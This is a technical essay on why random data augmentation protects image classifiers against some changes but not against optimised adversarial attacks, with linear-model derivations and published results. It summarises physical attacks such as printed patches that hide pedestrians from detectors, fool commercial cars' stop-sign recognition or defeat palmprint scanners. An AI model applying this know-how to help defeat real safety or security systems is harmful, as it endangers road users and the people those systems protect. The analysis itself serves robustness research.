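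Some newer models still have this problem. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that people did very well, while most of the models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, often failed. Gemini 1.5 was the exception. When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy fell to the models' level. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera cut the success rate of robot control models from over 90% to below 30%.

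### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers still randomise or vary conditions when designing physical attacks. *VIPA* (2026) describes patterns projected onto an object. The attacker optimises each pattern across several views, and the pattern then fools different classifiers from new viewpoints. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), specially designed 3D objects disrupted robots with moving cameras more effectively than flat patches did, and the attack carried over from simulation to real robots.

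Printed patches still work. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials at each distance and angle of 24 cm square patches that hide people from detectors. The patches worked best from directly in front and less well from 30 degrees to either side. *CAAP* (2026) reports a high success rate, in tests with ten people, for patches that stop a palmprint scanner from recognising someone. Making the scanner mistake one person for another was harder, even though an attack counted as successful if it worked in one of 20 photographs.

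Attacks on finished products are less reliable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put printed patches on stop and speed limit signs and drove four commercial car models past them. The patches came from three published attacks, which the team had to rebuild and optimise on publicly available networks.

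The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. The other two combinations succeeded every time, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that better renderers have largely solved the problem of making attacks work in the real world, and that transfer between models is now the most critical obstacle to practical attacks.

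Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory also helped. Three of the four car models remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it disappeared for a minute. A patch that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect it. If a patch has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 35% chance of working at all ten.

However, memory can't explain all the failures, because the car without it resisted every patch and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The manufacturers keep their systems secret, so it is also impossible to tell whether random training made any of the cars harder to fool.

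## Why random training stops some attacks and not others

Training on random changes protected classifiers fairly well against hue shifts and unusual poses, but hardly at all against optimised patches or small changes to every pixel. Much of the difference comes from how many numbers the attacker controls. An attacker who controls thousands can make their tiny effects add up, whereas in a random draw those effects nearly always cancel out.

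### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, is simple enough to show this exactly. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so it has d = 150,528 values. With the values x₁ to x_d scaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". The label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and training minimises the squared loss, (y − score)².

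Now add a random brightness offset to each colour channel during training. One random number shifts every red value, another shifts every green value and a third shifts every blue value. The three are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of τ. The red offset changes the score by the offset times R, the sum of all the red weights. With G and B for the green and blue sums, the loss averaged over the offsets is

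average loss = (y − score)² + τ² · (R² + G² + B²)

Training therefore pushes the three sums towards zero, which makes the classifier insensitive to brightness offsets. It does not constrain the other 150,525 independent directions in which the weights can vary. For example, if half the weights in each channel were +0.001 and the other half −0.001, all three sums and the penalty would be zero.

An attacker who wants to turn a dog into a cat lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the score falls by

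ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With a budget of 4/255 and weights of ±0.001, the attack lowers the score by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or 2.36. A dog image with the ideal score of 1 drops to −1.36, and the classifier labels it a cat.

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by 4/255 with equal probability. About half of the 150,528 effects raise the score and half lower it, so the typical total grows only with the square root of their number (about 388). The noise typically moves the score by about 0.006, compared with 2.36 for the attack. Training on such noise could therefore continue for years without drawing a pattern that makes the classifier label this dog a cat.

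The factor is 388 if the weights are all equal in size, and about 310 if they follow a bell curve. It would be small only if a few pixels determined nearly the whole score.

### What the attacker gains by choosing

More generally, if k settings have equal effects that add together, the most damaging combination moves the score √k times as far as a typical random one.

| What the attacker controls | Numbers | Advantage over a random draw |
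|---|---|---|
| Brightness of each colour channel | 3 | 1.7 times |
| Position and rotation of an object | 6 | 2.4 times |
| Detailed lighting from all directions | 147 | 12 times |
| A patch of 8 by 8 pixels | 192 | 14 times |
| Every value in a CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55 times |
| Every value in an ImageNet image | 150,528 | 388 times |

These figures are only a rough guide to real attacks. A patch is more dangerous than its place in the table suggests, because the attacker can set each of its values anywhere from 0 to 255. The effects of rotation are not additive. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, and random training can miss a narrow range of bad angles.

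That probably explains why training on one random rotation and shift per image gave almost no protection in Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet test, while training on the worst of ten gave a lot. When an attack has few settings, engineers can find most of the bad ones with a short search and train on those, though having few settings doesn't guarantee that random training will work.

### Why noise helps more than colour or style

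Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value during training gives the linear classifier a different penalty:

σ² · (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Training with noise penalises every weight, so it penalises sensitivity to changes in any direction. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) credits Bishop with the older result that, for shallow networks, training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) analyses random changes to the inputs of linear models using the mean and covariance of those changes. The covariance describes which values change together. A brightness offset changes all the red values together, so it penalises only the sum of their weights, while noise changes each value separately.

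Random painting styles fall somewhere in between, since they change many values at once but in patterns that follow brushwork and colour. This would explain why noise training did much better than style training against Gavrikov and Keuper's attacks at 0.5/255.

But the noise has to be very strong to match even a weak attack. With weights of equal size, noise must be 388 times larger than the attack to move the score as far. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, which makes a photograph extremely grainy, corresponds to an attack of only 0.26/255. Matching the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take noise with a standard deviation about six times the range from black to white. This is consistent with the finding that noise training helped at 0.5/255, while Sehwag and colleagues' network, trained on 24 transformations including noise, scored 0% at 2/255.

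### Random and chosen changes in deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, but several experiments suggest that they behave much like linear classifiers close to a given image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured the smallest change, by L2 size, that altered a network's answer. They then repeated the search using only m directions chosen at random out of the d available. They proved that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat,

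smallest change within m random directions ≈ √(d/m) × smallest change in any direction

With a single random direction, this gives the same √d as the linear classifier. They checked the formula on LeNet, an early network for small images, and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. The measured changes were on average within 10% of the prediction in every case, and within 4% on ImageNet. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived similar results for other kinds of noise and found that they also held for deep networks.

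The formula implies that blocking most directions of attack may not stop an attacker. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times larger than the smallest one that works with every direction available, and that may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built the change only from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gave them about one direction for every 228 pixel values. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network gave the wrong answer.

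Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, approached the question from the other side, starting with how often a network fails in random noise. For a linear classifier, that error rate determines the distance to the nearest error:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, over 20 times as far.

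Lowering the error rate on noisy images moves the nearest error away very slowly. At one error in a million noisy images, the nearest error is still only 0.48 away. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74. For the nearest error to be that far away, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to be below about one in 10⁶⁷. A network can therefore do almost perfectly in random noise and fail on every attacked image, as Zhang and colleagues' noise-trained network did.

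For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find, then compared the results with the formula. Most images were close to the prediction for a linear classifier, including on noise-trained networks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from this prediction, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied. Noise training mainly increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate, though it also moderately improved resistance to attack. Adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error.

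They also tested several published defences that stronger attacks had broken, including Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding. None of these defences improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, so testing on noisy images is a simple way to spot a defence that only masks gradients.

### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Directions can also differ in frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which change slowly across the picture, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. A brightness offset has the lowest frequency because it is the same everywhere. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to test images and recorded how often networks misclassified them.

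An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. The same trade-off appeared on damaged photographs. In the table, AutoAugment is a varied mixture of random transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its changes to brightness and contrast.

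| Training | Mean accuracy, 15 kinds of damage | Shot noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 92% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 86% | 78% | 95% | 95% |

Shot noise consists largely of fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect broad areas. A network that relies less on fine detail has to rely more on the coarse patterns that fog disturbs.

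Networks use fine detail because it helps them classify images. ImageNet networks that received only the high-frequency part of each photograph, which is nearly invisible to people, were still more than 50% accurate. Random changes in colour and lighting leave much of this detail intact, so training with them does little to reduce the network's reliance on it, which an attacker can exploit.

The account has clear limits, though, because training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption is evidently not always enough to protect against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to help with fog. Instead, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

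Adversarial examples can contain coarse changes as well as fine detail. When PGD attacked the ordinary network, its changes to the images were spread evenly across frequencies. When it attacked the adversarially trained network, they were mostly low-frequency. Removing fine detail from the input, for example with JPEG compression, therefore can't be expected to stop attacks.

Later work also found more variation between networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design. Gavrikov and Keuper found that no preference for high or low frequencies could explain the results of their 48 ResNet-50 networks across all tests.

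### When two kinds of protection conflict

So far, random training has failed against pixel attacks because it covers too few of the directions in which an attack can change an image. Another problem is that the features that resist one attack are sometimes the ones another attack can change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple problem with one strong feature and many weak ones.

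Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for one class or −0.03 for the other. One clue alone is almost useless, but their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. The strong clue's sign is equally reliable, because it averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of a third.

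An L-infinity attack of size 0.06 changes the average sum of the weak clues from +300 to −300 but barely affects the strong clue, so a classifier that must resist this attack should use the strong clue. Rotating or shifting the image moves the strong clue to another position, where it is hidden among the weak ones. Their sum hardly changes, so it is the better clue to use against rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, as the number of possible positions grows, no classifier can do much better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

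Their CIFAR-10 experiments showed the same conflict in a milder form. A network adversarially trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83% of images correctly under those attacks, but 0.0% under an L-infinity attack that changed pixels by up to 4/255. A network trained on pixel changes scored 71.0% under the pixel attack and about 9% under rotations and shifts. Since even training on the worst rotations gave no protection against pixel changes, training on random rotations is unlikely to do better.

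Training on whichever attack did more damage to each image worked fairly well. The resulting network classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could choose either attack, against an upper limit of 71.0% set by the separate networks. The conflict lowered accuracy by about five points, far less than in the simplified problem. When the attacker combined a partial rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change, accuracy fell to 56.0%, so training on the two kinds of change separately did not fully protect against their combination.

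The same conflict may affect random changes that engineers add to adversarial training. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that removing random shear, rotation and translation from the training mix raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.11% to 48.80%. Among the changes to colour and similar properties, varying the colour balance helped most. The 0.69-point gain is small, and the geometric changes barely lowered robust accuracy when training also penalised inconsistent predictions.

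### Attacks that the designers did not foresee

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test for this situation, using six attacks that designers are not supposed to train on. Three add optimised fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The others warp the image, change the numbers that JPEG uses to store it, or alter pixels within a limit on the total change (an L1 budget).

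Random fog and snow did little harm to classifiers, but optimised versions caused confident errors. The optimised snowflakes did more damage than the random ones even though they were fainter.

Kang and colleagues scored each network against each attack at six strengths. A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks adversarially trained on that attack. The mean in the table covers all six attacks, and the last column shows an ordinary L-infinity attack for comparison.

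| Training of ResNet-50 | Mean, six attacks | Warping | Fog | Snow | JPEG | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.2 | 24.9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| With Stylized-ImageNet | 14.6 | 26.0 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Noise on small areas | 16.2 | 28.2 | 23.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 23.2 | 38.8 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 1.8 | 6.1 |

Random styles made almost no difference. AugMix gained 13 or 14 points against warping, fog and snow, although its designers had not prepared it for these attacks. But it gained nothing against the JPEG attack, which adjusts a separate set of numbers for each small block of the image, and very little against L-infinity attacks. Random training helped least when the attacker could make many small, independent changes.

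Adversarial training carried over much better. In a separate comparison of networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, training against L2 attacks raised the mean score from 14.0 to 50.7. But raising the L-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 lowered the mean for the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8, even though it improved the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1. Networks trained on calculated attacks can therefore become too specialised, much like networks trained on a single random transformation.

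### Could enough variety close the gap?

Some researchers think random training fails against some attacks because it has too little variety, not because it is random. AutoAugment and AugMix support this view to some extent, since both combine simple changes and helped classifiers handle problems they weren't trained on. Tobin and colleagues' robots also needed a wide range of textures before domain randomisation worked well. Enough different changes might leave an attacker few directions to use.

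The strongest evidence for this comes from *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022), which trained networks on an artificial visual task with enough data to approximate an infinite supply. Attacks still succeeded almost everywhere, but 90% of the errors disappeared when the attacker could use only images that the task could produce. Training with Gaussian noise, which widens the range of training images in every direction, had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly on images close to the true boundary between classes.

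Real datasets are much smaller. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15. With that noise added, the network classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images. Generating unlimited random noise doesn't make up for having a limited number of photographs. A simulator can also generate new objects and scenes, so it might come closer to the conditions of Kindermans and Staats's experiment. But after training on about half a million rendered images, Madan and colleagues still found misclassified images close to correctly classified ones.

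In 2025, Yoo and Yoon proved that random changes to training images improve a bound on a network's errors under new conditions if the changes can produce every image within some distance of the original. A network that fits all these images also has flat minima, meaning that small changes to its weights barely affect its loss. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produced many images close to the originals, RandAugment and PixMix produced few, and random styles produced practically none. Style training may therefore do so little against pixel attacks partly because its images are too far from the originals to cover the small changes an attacker makes.

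However, the theory requires only that each nearby image has some chance of appearing, and it assumes that the network makes no errors anywhere in the randomised distribution. Images have thousands of dimensions, so a training run samples almost none of the nearby ones. In Yoo and Yoon's own tests, none of the five methods improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including AugMix, which came closest to meeting the theory's condition.

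Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, make the most direct case for variety. They argue that a combination of different random changes matters more than any single one, and report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% |
| RandAugment | 92.60% | 6.37% | 3.72% |
| AugMix | 92.02% | 3.75% | 4.75% |
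| Their method | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% |

The large gain depends on calculated changes as well as random ones. The method first trains a separate network, the generator, to add small pixel changes that raise a classifier's loss. It gives the classifier new random weights at the start of each epoch, so the generator can't specialise in one classifier's weaknesses. The method then freezes the generator and uses it to alter the training images. This takes less computation than ordinary adversarial training.

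Wang and colleagues also found that softened labels, which give the wrong classes a small share of the probability, raised RandAugment's accuracy from 6.37% to 43.48%. The 6.37% matches the FGSM result, so this gain was apparently measured with FGSM alone and might disappear under a stronger attack. Their PGD results may be unreliable too. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network scored 2.81% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 5.98% under PGD, which takes many. Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack doing more damage than a multi-step one as a sign that the attack is failing. The main comparison did not include AutoAttack, which would be a better test of the 48.83%.

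Variety may be more useful when the examples are themselves attacks. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on several types of attack and added a penalty when the loss differed between them:

training loss = average loss over the attacks + β · variance of the loss between attacks

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the share of images classified correctly under every attack tested rose from 16.9% with the best earlier method to 23.5%. Accuracy also improved against attacks that the networks had not trained on, though it often fell on unaltered images. The gain came from making protection more even across calculated attacks, so it isn't evidence that random colours or textures could do the same.

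Probabilistic robustness, a method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is a compromise between average and worst-case training. It trains a classifier to be right under most of the permitted changes instead of all. It is meant to avoid the excessive caution of adversarial training while protecting better than training on the average loss. That may be enough for a robot in ordinary light, but an attacker can still search for the changes that cause errors.
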